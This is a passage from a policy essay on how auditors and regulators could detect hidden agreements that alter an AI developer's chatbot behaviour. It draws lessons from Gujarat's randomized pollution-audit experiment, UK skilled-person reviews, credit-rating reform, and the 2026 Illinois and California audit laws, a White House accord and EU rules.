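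Clause 4 excludes ordinary customer configuration. A bank that uses a developer's model in its own app might instruct it to discuss only the bank's accounts. The bank's customers can see whose app it is, and a developer might have many thousands of customers like the bank. Listing all their instructions would make the few agreements an auditor needs to see hard to find. The Estonian version of ChatGPT would probably go on the list, as would Anthropic's models for national security agencies, but neither company would lose much by naming arrangements it has already announced.

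Unless a law backed it, a false attestation of this kind would usually be a breach of contract rather than perjury. If the developer published the attestation, the FTC might be able to treat it as misleading consumers, as it did with Facebook's statements about privacy.

The signers would clearly have to list the hotel deal or sign a false statement. The chain asked for the change, so clause 1 covers it even if the payment was part of a larger contract for customer support. Clause 2 covers the German version even if the developer's main version is unaltered. The exclusion in clause 4 doesn't apply, because the change affects people using the developer's own chatbot.

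For a harder test, suppose a minister tells a developer's lobbyist that his government finds the chatbot's answers about a disputed border disrespectful. The developer is waiting for the same government to approve a data centre. The lobbyist promises nothing but mentions the complaint to a colleague. Two months later, a team that reviews political answers softens the ones about the border, and the government approves the data centre. The team may have acted on the complaint, or it may have independently found the old answers one-sided. The signers could honestly leave the change off the list, because they have no evidence that the complaint led to it.

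The draft could require a second list, of every government complaint or request about a model's answers and any change to answers on the same subject within the next six months. The signers would not have to decide whether the complaint or request caused the change. The list would probably include the border case, provided the lobbyist reported the conversation. It would also include an embassy's request to correct the date of a treaty, so the auditor would have to read enough of the files to tell the two apart.

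## Gujarat's pollution audits: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Executives' sworn statements need to be checked, and in most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. In 2009 and 2010, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and four economists ran an experiment with 473 factories, testing a different way of choosing and paying auditors at about half of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that false reports fell by about 80% and that those factories polluted less.

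### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. A team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

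The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants still chose their auditors and negotiated the fee.

Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants under this system later reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably inventing some of the readings. The board did not trust the reports and hardly reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to end the scheme, arguing that the board never followed up, but they lost.

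### Four changes at once

The economists randomly selected 233 of the plants, all near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, for a reformed system. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
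- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that anyone might check their work, so the economists could see how honestly auditors usually reported.

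The audits were not very honest. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, but the repeat readings put 59% of the plants over it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. A reading just under the limit shows that a plant complies without looking suspiciously low.

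The reform closed most of the gap. The table shows approximate results for all pollutants, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues:

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the reformed system. The reform therefore changed what existing auditors reported, in addition to any effect it had by attracting honest ones.

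### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was about 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

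This result is less certain than the one about false reports. The plausible range is about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations, and part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

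The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the board found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate audits of AI developers might change little unless someone acts on the worst findings.

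Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change made auditors honest

The economists tested the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat readings or the higher fee, or whether Arthur Andersen would have audited Enron better if someone else had paid its fees.

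Some weaker evidence bears on two parts of the reform. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The timing is consistent with an effect of the pay, but this is a comparison over time, and something else could have changed that January. Auditors also seem to have reported more accurately at plants outside the reform after a recent repeat reading there, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

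Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without repeat readings, auditors could pocket a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose whom to hire, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings. This reasoning is convincing, and it suggests that AI developers would gain little by paying into a common fund while still picking their own evaluators.

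Gujarat adopted only part of the package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the economists belong, reports that software has assigned auditors at random since early 2015, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019, the board had not introduced repeat readings, and its officials were checking the reports from their desks. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the omission. Nobody seems to have measured whether the partial version works as well as the full package.

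India's national audit office, the CAG, confirms that the board still assigns auditors every year. Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning* reports the CAG's complaints that the audit reports are not public and omit data on chimney emissions, and that the board has too few staff.

### Something the auditor could measure

Gujarat's auditors knew what to look for and where to find it. An honest auditor with the right equipment could measure emissions with a probe in the chimney, and a second auditor could repeat the measurement ten days later. The experiment corrected false reports of something auditors could measure, but it did not test whether independent auditors would find things that nobody showed them.

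In the hotel case, suppose a regulator assigns the AI auditor at random and pays a flat fee. The auditor asks for the developer's sales contracts and receives all but the one with the hotel chain. A second auditor repeats the work with the same contracts and reaches the same conclusion, so the first auditor would earn the top fee under Gujarat's measure of accuracy.

The experiment also left plants some ways to hide pollution. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment or turn down the boiler that day, much as a developer could give an auditor a cleaner version of its model. They could also file no report. About three in ten didn't file in a given year, and the reform did not clearly change that.

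A regulator could adapt the repeat readings to test whether auditors find side agreements. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could ask a developer to add a harmless sponsored instruction to one version of its chatbot and put a matching contract in its files, then pay the auditor a bonus for finding both. This would show whether auditors read the files and test more than the main version. But a developer with a real deal to hide would probably hide it better, and would know which contract was the test.

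Appointing auditors independently mainly makes them more willing to pursue evidence they already have. For example, an auditor that Informix could not replace might have insisted on investigating all 20 suspect customers instead of five.

The earlier calculation for AI audits gave a hypothetical 80% chance to each of four conditions (scope, evidence, incentive and permission to report), which made the chance of a report about 41%. If public appointment raised incentive and permission to 95% each, the chance of a report would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 58%. Most of the remaining cases would go unreported because the deal was out of scope or the auditor never received the evidence.

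### Reviewers, inspectors and rating agencies

A regulator-appointed auditor is one that a public authority chooses, no matter who pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can appoint one under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 when it has concerns about a firm or needs further analysis. It can choose the reviewer, known as a skilled person, or let the firm choose. Either way, the FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays.

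The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* lists 31 new reviews that year, and the FCA chose the reviewer in only five. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of about £2.5 million each, but costs vary widely. Three reviews in the insurance sector cost about £625,000 altogether, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). A large AI developer could easily afford the average review, while a small one might struggle.

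The most useful part of this model for finding side agreements is the regulator's control over the audit's scope. A regulator could order a review of every contract under which some users get different answers, and the developer could not narrow the review to the safety of the main chatbot. But the regulator would first need a reason to order the review, and it might not have one if the deal were well hidden.

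Public employees can also examine companies themselves, as bank supervisors do. They have no clients to please, and they work for the body that can impose penalties. Gujarat has long had such inspectors, but the High Court created the audits because inspections seemed to be failing. The board regulates about 20,000 plants with limited staff. The economists also tested more frequent inspections, and Grantome's summary of their research grant describes the gains as costly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than factories in Gujarat, so permanent inspectors are more realistic for AI. The UK AI Security Institute already employs people who could do some of this work, though it has relied on developers' cooperation for access.

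The United States came close to assigning credit-rating agencies, the firms that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Bond issuers choose which agencies rate them, so an agency that gives generous ratings can win more business. In 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment, under which a board would assign agencies to provide initial ratings, according to HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals*. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's summary, describes the weaker final law, which required the SEC to study the idea for structured finance, such as bundles of mortgages, and then to adopt an assignment system unless it found a better alternative.

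The SEC did not adopt a system for assigning rating agencies. Its staff completed the study in December 2012, and the title page of the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) states that the Commission had expressed no view on it. The law firm Orrick summarised the staff's three options: assign agencies, modify an existing SEC programme, or pay agencies differently. The staff recommended a roundtable to discuss them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) also reported that the staff wanted more research before a decision. At that stage, the SEC had postponed the idea without showing that it would fail.

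### Scarce auditors, leaks and political pressure

A regulator can't assign AI auditors at random if hardly anyone is qualified. Brundage and colleagues note that there are few technical experts and that many of them hold equity in frontier AI companies. They therefore accept that auditing may need alternative safeguards, provided the auditor justifies and discloses any departure from the usual independence rules.

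Even a small pool of auditors can support random assignment. If one of five qualified auditors is lenient, a developer that chooses its own auditor can pick that one every time, while a random draw would pick it a fifth of the time. The pool may also grow if the work pays properly. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the reformed system than it had plants for. Much of the search for side agreements is reading contracts and tracing payments, which lawyers and accountants can do without knowing how to train a model.

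An AI auditor would need time to learn how a developer works, so randomly assigning a new one every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries, giving the example of a financial auditor who has to learn a client's books. But with longer assignments, a bad auditor would also stay longer.

Leaks are a more serious concern, because a developer that must accept whichever auditor it is assigned can't reject one with poor security. The regulator could limit the draw to auditors who have passed a security check, and it could punish leaks. India's national rules for environmental auditors (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) treat disclosing confidential information without permission as professional misconduct, and the government can permanently ban an auditor who does it. But the confidentiality duty covers all information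 about the project, so an auditor might have to stay silent about an important finding that the authorities ignored. A rule for AI could avoid this by requiring the regulator to publish a summary that names the type of agreement and leaves out prices and technical details.

The Indian rules also require random assignment of auditors. But *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (Mongabay-India, 2025) explains that companies can hire the same auditors to check their own compliance. Experts told Mongabay-India that the scheme's integrity would depend on the auditors' independence. An AI regulator could protect that independence by barring auditors from taking paid work from any developer they could be assigned to audit.

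Political pressure could also affect a regulator that appoints auditors. A minister who wants a popular AI company to succeed might push for a friendly auditor, a narrow scope or a long delay before publication. Gujarat's software guards fairly well against the choice of a friendly auditor because no official picks the auditor, but it does not address scope or delay. A law could fix a minimum scope and a publication date in advance, and send the report to several bodies so that no single one could suppress it. A government could still leave the regulator with too few staff.

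### When the government is the counterparty

These safeguards may fail if the government that appoints the auditor also asked for the change. In the earlier example of the disputed border, if the minister's government also appointed the auditor, it could exclude political answers from the audit. The developer would have no reason to object, since both parties would benefit from a weak audit. This could be worse than an ordinary developer-commissioned audit, because the public might trust an official auditor more.

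A government could gain this control through fairly ordinary provisions, like those in India's environmental rules. Under those rules, the central government can give auditors binding directions, and an official's report prevails over an auditor's if the two conflict. These provisions make sense when the government's main worry is a corrupt auditor, but in an audit of the government's own deal with an AI developer, they would let one party to the deal overrule the auditor.

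One remedy is to have a body that the government does not control appoint the auditor. A court ordered Gujarat's audits after farmers sued the government. The pollution board later needed the court's approval to change the scheme, and waited about three years to get it. A court or legislature would probably manage AI audits slowly and without much expertise, but a minister could not quietly change the terms.

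A national audit office could also look for the agreement in the government's records. The ministry has its own copy of the contract and its own emails, and auditors of public spending already examine ministries. The CAG's criticism of Gujarat's pollution board shows that one public body will sometimes report on another's failures. Such an audit would work best for written deals that involve public money, since a minister's remark to a lobbyist might leave no record.

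The danger is smaller when the counterparty is a foreign government. An auditor appointed in the United States would have no obvious reason to protect the United Arab Emirates when examining the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was reportedly designing for that country. It would have more reason to be careful with OpenAI's contract with the US military. Auditors appointed by several countries could therefore catch some of what the others miss, provided each could examine the versions that the developer serves abroad. Governments might refuse such access to protect their own secrets, or agree to ignore each other's deals.

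Classified contracts would remain the hardest case. Auditors with security clearances could report to a legislative committee, which could question the ministry in private. The public might learn only that someone had reviewed the contract, and would have to trust the committee to object if the government had asked for something improper.

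## What the new AI audit rules let an auditor demand

AI developers have so far admitted auditors voluntarily and negotiated the terms. In 2026, Illinois became the only US state to require outside audits of the largest developers. California passed two laws about AI auditors, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Neither the laws nor the accord has a rule about agreements to change how a model behaves, so an auditor who wanted to see such an agreement would have to rely on more general clauses.

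Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Starting in 2028, it requires audits for developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither New York nor California requires independent audits of frontier developers, so New York's RAISE Act would not help an auditor gain access to one.

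California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) has a state agency designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The White House accord followed on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

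| | Illinois act | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | Yes, every year from 2028 | None | None | A voluntary promise |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | No rule, but the auditor must register from 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No rule |
| Who pays | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer may pay a reasonable fee | The developer may pay market rates; the fee can't depend on the result | No rule |
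| Subject of the audit | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk | Controls needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system | Whether the developer's controls work as intended |
| Records the auditor may demand | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No right to records | No right to records | No right to records |
| Penalty for misleading the auditor | A civil penalty for some false statements | None | None | None |
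| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | No findings | No findings | No findings |

Under all four rules, a developer can choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. A developer in Illinois that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year without anyone's approval, whereas Facebook needs a majority of its board's privacy committee to agree before it can remove its assessor.

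### An audit of catastrophic risk

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which deals with catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Only three causes count: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision; and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

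Section 10 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it manages these risks. The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The auditor checks whether the developer has done these things.

The developer writes the framework, much as Facebook wrote the assertions that PwC tested. The act lists ten topics for the framework but lets the developer decide most of what it promises on each. A vague framework would therefore give an auditor little to find fault with.

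The auditor has a right to the materials reasonably necessary for this work. The hotel contract almost certainly isn't among them, because a chatbot that names one chain first doesn't endanger lives. The auditor could more easily justify asking for a list of model versions, to check that the developer had published a transparency report on every substantially modified one. But the framework sets out how the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, and one added sentence about hotels is unlikely to qualify. Even if it did, the report would not have to name who asked for the change.

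The auditor might still come across the deal by accident. The act requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, so a thorough auditor might ask who can change a system prompt, because the staff who can add a sentence about hotels may also be able to remove a safety instruction about nerve agents. If the auditor checked the approvals for a random 100 of 2,000 logged changes, it would have a 5% chance of picking the hotel change. If the approval form named the chain, the auditor could ask for the contract, but the developer could reasonably reply that the contract had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

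Some side agreements would clearly fall within the audit's scope. Suppose a drug company pays a developer $20 million for a version of its model with a looser filter on questions about viruses, but the developer's framework promises the ordinary filter on every version. The auditor would need each version's filter settings to check that promise, and would have a good argument for seeing the contract, which would show who could use the looser version and when. If the breach of the framework was material, the auditor's report would have to describe it and the developer's reasons for it. If the framework allowed exceptions for approved customers, the auditor could still check whether the developer had followed its approval procedure.

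The developer could not avoid this by calling the drug company's version a new, smaller product. The calculations used to train the original model count toward the threshold, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. The rule may also narrow the kind of gap that left some of Facebook's affiliates out of PwC's assessment. A subsidiary that fine-tuned a frontier model might itself count as a large developer, because the revenue test includes its affiliates' revenue. But the act would not cover a separate model that the developer trained for the drug company using less computing power than the threshold.

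The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so an auditor would have less reason to examine a model version with relaxed safeguards made for a US intelligence agency. The exclusion doesn't mention foreign governments.

### False statements and insiders

A large developer in Illinois may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The ban presumably covers what the developer tells its auditor, because it isn't limited to public statements. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

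In the drug company case, a developer that told its auditor that every version had the ordinary filter would clearly break this rule. Lying about the hotel deal would probably be legal under the act, because the deal is unrelated to catastrophic risk. It might be illegal if the developer hid the deal by leaving the German version off a list the auditor was using to check the framework.

The act doesn't list refusing an auditor's request for records as a violation that carries a penalty. It does penalise a developer that fails to have an audit "as required", and the attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary records doesn't meet the requirements. No court has considered that argument, because the audits haven't begun.

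The penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest the audits cover, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. A developer that earned $20 million from the drug company could pay the largest first penalty and keep $19 million. The damage to its reputation might cost it more. Only the attorney general can sue, and the company pays the penalties rather than the people who lied. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, but no executive of the developer has to sign anything for the audit, whereas insurance executives attest to their reinsurance contracts.

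At Informix, insiders told the auditors about the side agreements. The Illinois act gives some insiders new protection. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who tells the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously and give monthly updates on the investigation.

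These protections would not have covered people like the Informix informants. They apply to employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, which would exclude most finance and sales staff. The act also leaves the auditor off its list of people whom an employee may safely tell. An engineer who told the auditor about the drug company's filter would be protected only if another law applied, such as Illinois's general whistleblower law, whose protections the act leaves in place. The General Assembly could fix this by adding the auditor to the list.

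### What the auditor can report in Illinois

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, which is useful even when the auditor finds nothing. If the report lists test results and safety documents but no customer contracts, readers will know that the auditor didn't look at contracts.

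An auditor who came across the hotel deal would not have to report it, because the deal would not breach Section 10. The act does not forbid the auditor to include it either, but the developer may impose confidentiality requirements, which could easily cover a customer's contract. Those requirements presumably could not cover what the act requires the report to include, such as material breaches of the framework.

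The developer, not the auditor, redacts the published copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for at least five years. The permitted reasons do not include embarrassment or ordinary commercial confidentiality. To remove the drug company's name, a developer would have to argue that the name was a trade secret or that publishing it would endanger someone. Either argument might succeed, since a company with a model that answers questions about dangerous viruses would be an attractive target for thieves.

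State officials can request access to the report, but they receive it with the same redactions as the public copy, so an Illinois official might know no more than a reader of the developer's website. The FTC, by contrast, received PwC's 2013 finding about phone makers years before the public did. However, the act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps during a lawsuit.

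The California Legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and let the state's attorney general see the unredacted report on request, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois could give its own attorney general the same access without making any more information public. At least one reader outside the developer's control could then see the auditor's full findings.

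### California's rules for auditors

AB 1405 regulates the auditor and requires almost nothing of the developer. From 2029, anyone who conducts a covered audit must register with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test for dangerous capabilities, like those METR runs, might well fall outside that definition.

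An auditor under AB 1405 would have no right to see the hotel contract. Whether the auditor had a reason to ask for it would depend on which state law the audit concerned. A hidden commercial preference might be relevant to an audit of compliance with a consumer protection law, for example, but not to an audit of security controls.

The best clause for exposing side agreements requires the auditor's report to describe any matter within scope that the auditor did not assess, and any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". If a developer refused to hand over its customer contracts during an audit that needed them, the auditor would have to report that. Brundage and colleagues recommended much the same thing, and California has made it law. But the clause can't cover a contract the auditor has never heard of. The auditor also gives the report to the developer,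 and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The independence rules address several problems from earlier cases. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, which would rule out an arrangement like Arthur Andersen's with Enron. Anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit while working for the developer must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Team members may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but they may take one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

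Legislators also dropped a confidentiality rule. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill allowed an auditor to disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or for certain purposes, such as obeying a subpoena or answering a regulator's official inquiry. The final law has neither the restriction nor the exceptions, so the auditor's contract will usually determine what the auditor can disclose, and a developer can set stricter limits than the earlier version did. The law protects an auditor's employees if they report their own firm's violations to the state, but not if they report a side agreement they found at a client.

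SB 813 is further from giving an auditor any power. By 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. A designated organisation must report each year on its methods, governance and changes in funding, but not on what it found at any developer. The agency must have procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in its audit reports, but the law sets no penalty for a developer that misleads an organisation.

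The law gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This should encourage some developers to hire auditors, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a lenient auditor with a narrow scope, because an audit that never looked at customer contracts might still impress a jury. If the other side's lawyers found out what the audit had left out, they could point it out.

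BSA, a software trade group, told legislators that a state-specific framework for such organisations remained premature, even after they had removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and made clear that audits were optional. There is a fair argument for waiting, because AI auditing has few accepted standards and 50 different sets of state criteria would be expensive to follow. But under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and let one audit satisfy similar requirements, which would reduce the cost.

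### An accord about intended behaviour

The White House accord has four parts: internal controls on each company's frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

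Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This wording suits unintended behavior, such as a model hacking another company's computers, but it suits the hotel deal badly because the developer intends the chatbot to name the chain first. An auditor could find all the controls working and never have a reason to ask about the contract. The accord also gives the auditor no right to see the contract and sets no terms for publication.

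A company could choose to bring such deals within the accord, because the accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats only as examples of areas for controls. If OpenAI made its promise about paid answers an internal control, an auditor checking that control would have a reason to read its advertising contracts, and probably other large customers' contracts too. The auditor would then report any bad news directly to the board committee, instead of through the managers who had made the deal. Such a report on Chewco would have helped Enron's directors in 1997.

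### Audits under European law

The closest working precedent for the Illinois audits is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, also draws the comparison. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions, and not hamper the audit. An auditor who can't reach an opinion on some point must explain why.

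The European audits would be much more useful than the Illinois ones in a case like the hotel deal, because the Digital Services Act regulates paid promotion directly. A platform must label each advertisement and show on whose behalf it appears, and the yearly audit covers that duty. If the hotel chain paid a large platform to put its hotels first, the auditor would have good reason to look for the contract and could report an unlabelled advertisement as a breach.

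But the act defines an advertisement as something a platform shows in return for payment specifically for promoting it. If the developer gave the chain preference without charging for it, to win a large customer support contract, the preference might not count as an advertisement. The audit would also cover a chatbot only if the European Commission had designated it as a very large platform or search engine.

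Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree, with some exceptions, to let independent evaluators test those models for severe risks, including large-scale manipulation, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A government's hidden changes to a chatbot's political answers might conceivably count as manipulation, but a preference for one hotel chain almost certainly would not, so an evaluator would have little reason to ask about it.

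### Trade secrets and security

Developers worry about a right to inspect contracts and model weights for the same reasons they give in voluntary evaluations, mainly theft and the loss of trade secrets. The Illinois act lets a developer restrict the auditor's note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything, and require the auditor to read records on the developer's premises. The developer can use these measures to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. For contracts, these safeguards meet most of the objection and make it harder for the developer to argue that a contract is too sensitive for the auditor to see at all.

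However, a developer could make an audit much weaker by using the safeguards aggressively. For example, it could comply with the act by offering a reading room but banning notebooks. An auditor looking for a side agreement may need to compare hundreds of contracts with thousands of changes to a model, which nobody can do from memory. A sensible compromise would be to let the auditor take notes on a computer that stays in the building.

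Restrictions on copying may also conflict with the auditor's duty under AB 1405 to keep the documentation behind its results for at least ten years. If a developer in California refused to let any records leave its office, the auditor might be unable to support its conclusions later or defend itself against a complaint. The developer could store a sealed copy for the auditor, but the auditor would have to trust the developer not to open or lose it.

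Developers also have reason to worry about the auditor's own security. Under SB 813, the state must consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a designated organisation. Illinois relies on the developer to choose a careful auditor and impose suitable precautions, which is one advantage of letting the developer choose.

The Illinois act does not give auditors access to classified contracts. It cannot grant a federal security clearance, and its access clause doesn't override federal secrecy law. An auditor without clearance could at most record that a classified version existed and that nobody on the team had examined it, and only if the developer was allowed to disclose that it existed.

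### How the rules could change

A federal law could largely replace the Illinois audit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, but large developers would still hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar system would work there.

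Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules if the state has designated that standard as equivalent. To qualify, the federal standard must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's and cover the reporting of safety incidents. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because none of its four parts covers reporting incidents to a government. If Congress passes an audit law, the right to records it gives auditors will matter more to most developers than the one in Illinois law.

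Illinois may also amend its own act. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends. The legislature could bring the hotel deal into the audit by adding to the transparency report a list of changes that outside parties had requested to how a model treats particular products, organisations or political questions. The list would have to cover small changes as well as substantial ones, or it would omit a sentence added to a system prompt.

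Because the audit covers every requirement in Section 10, the auditor would then have to check that list, and the contracts behind it would become reasonably necessary for the audit. If a developer left the hotel chain off the list, its published document would not comply with the act, and the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million even without proof that the chatbot's answers had harmed anyone.
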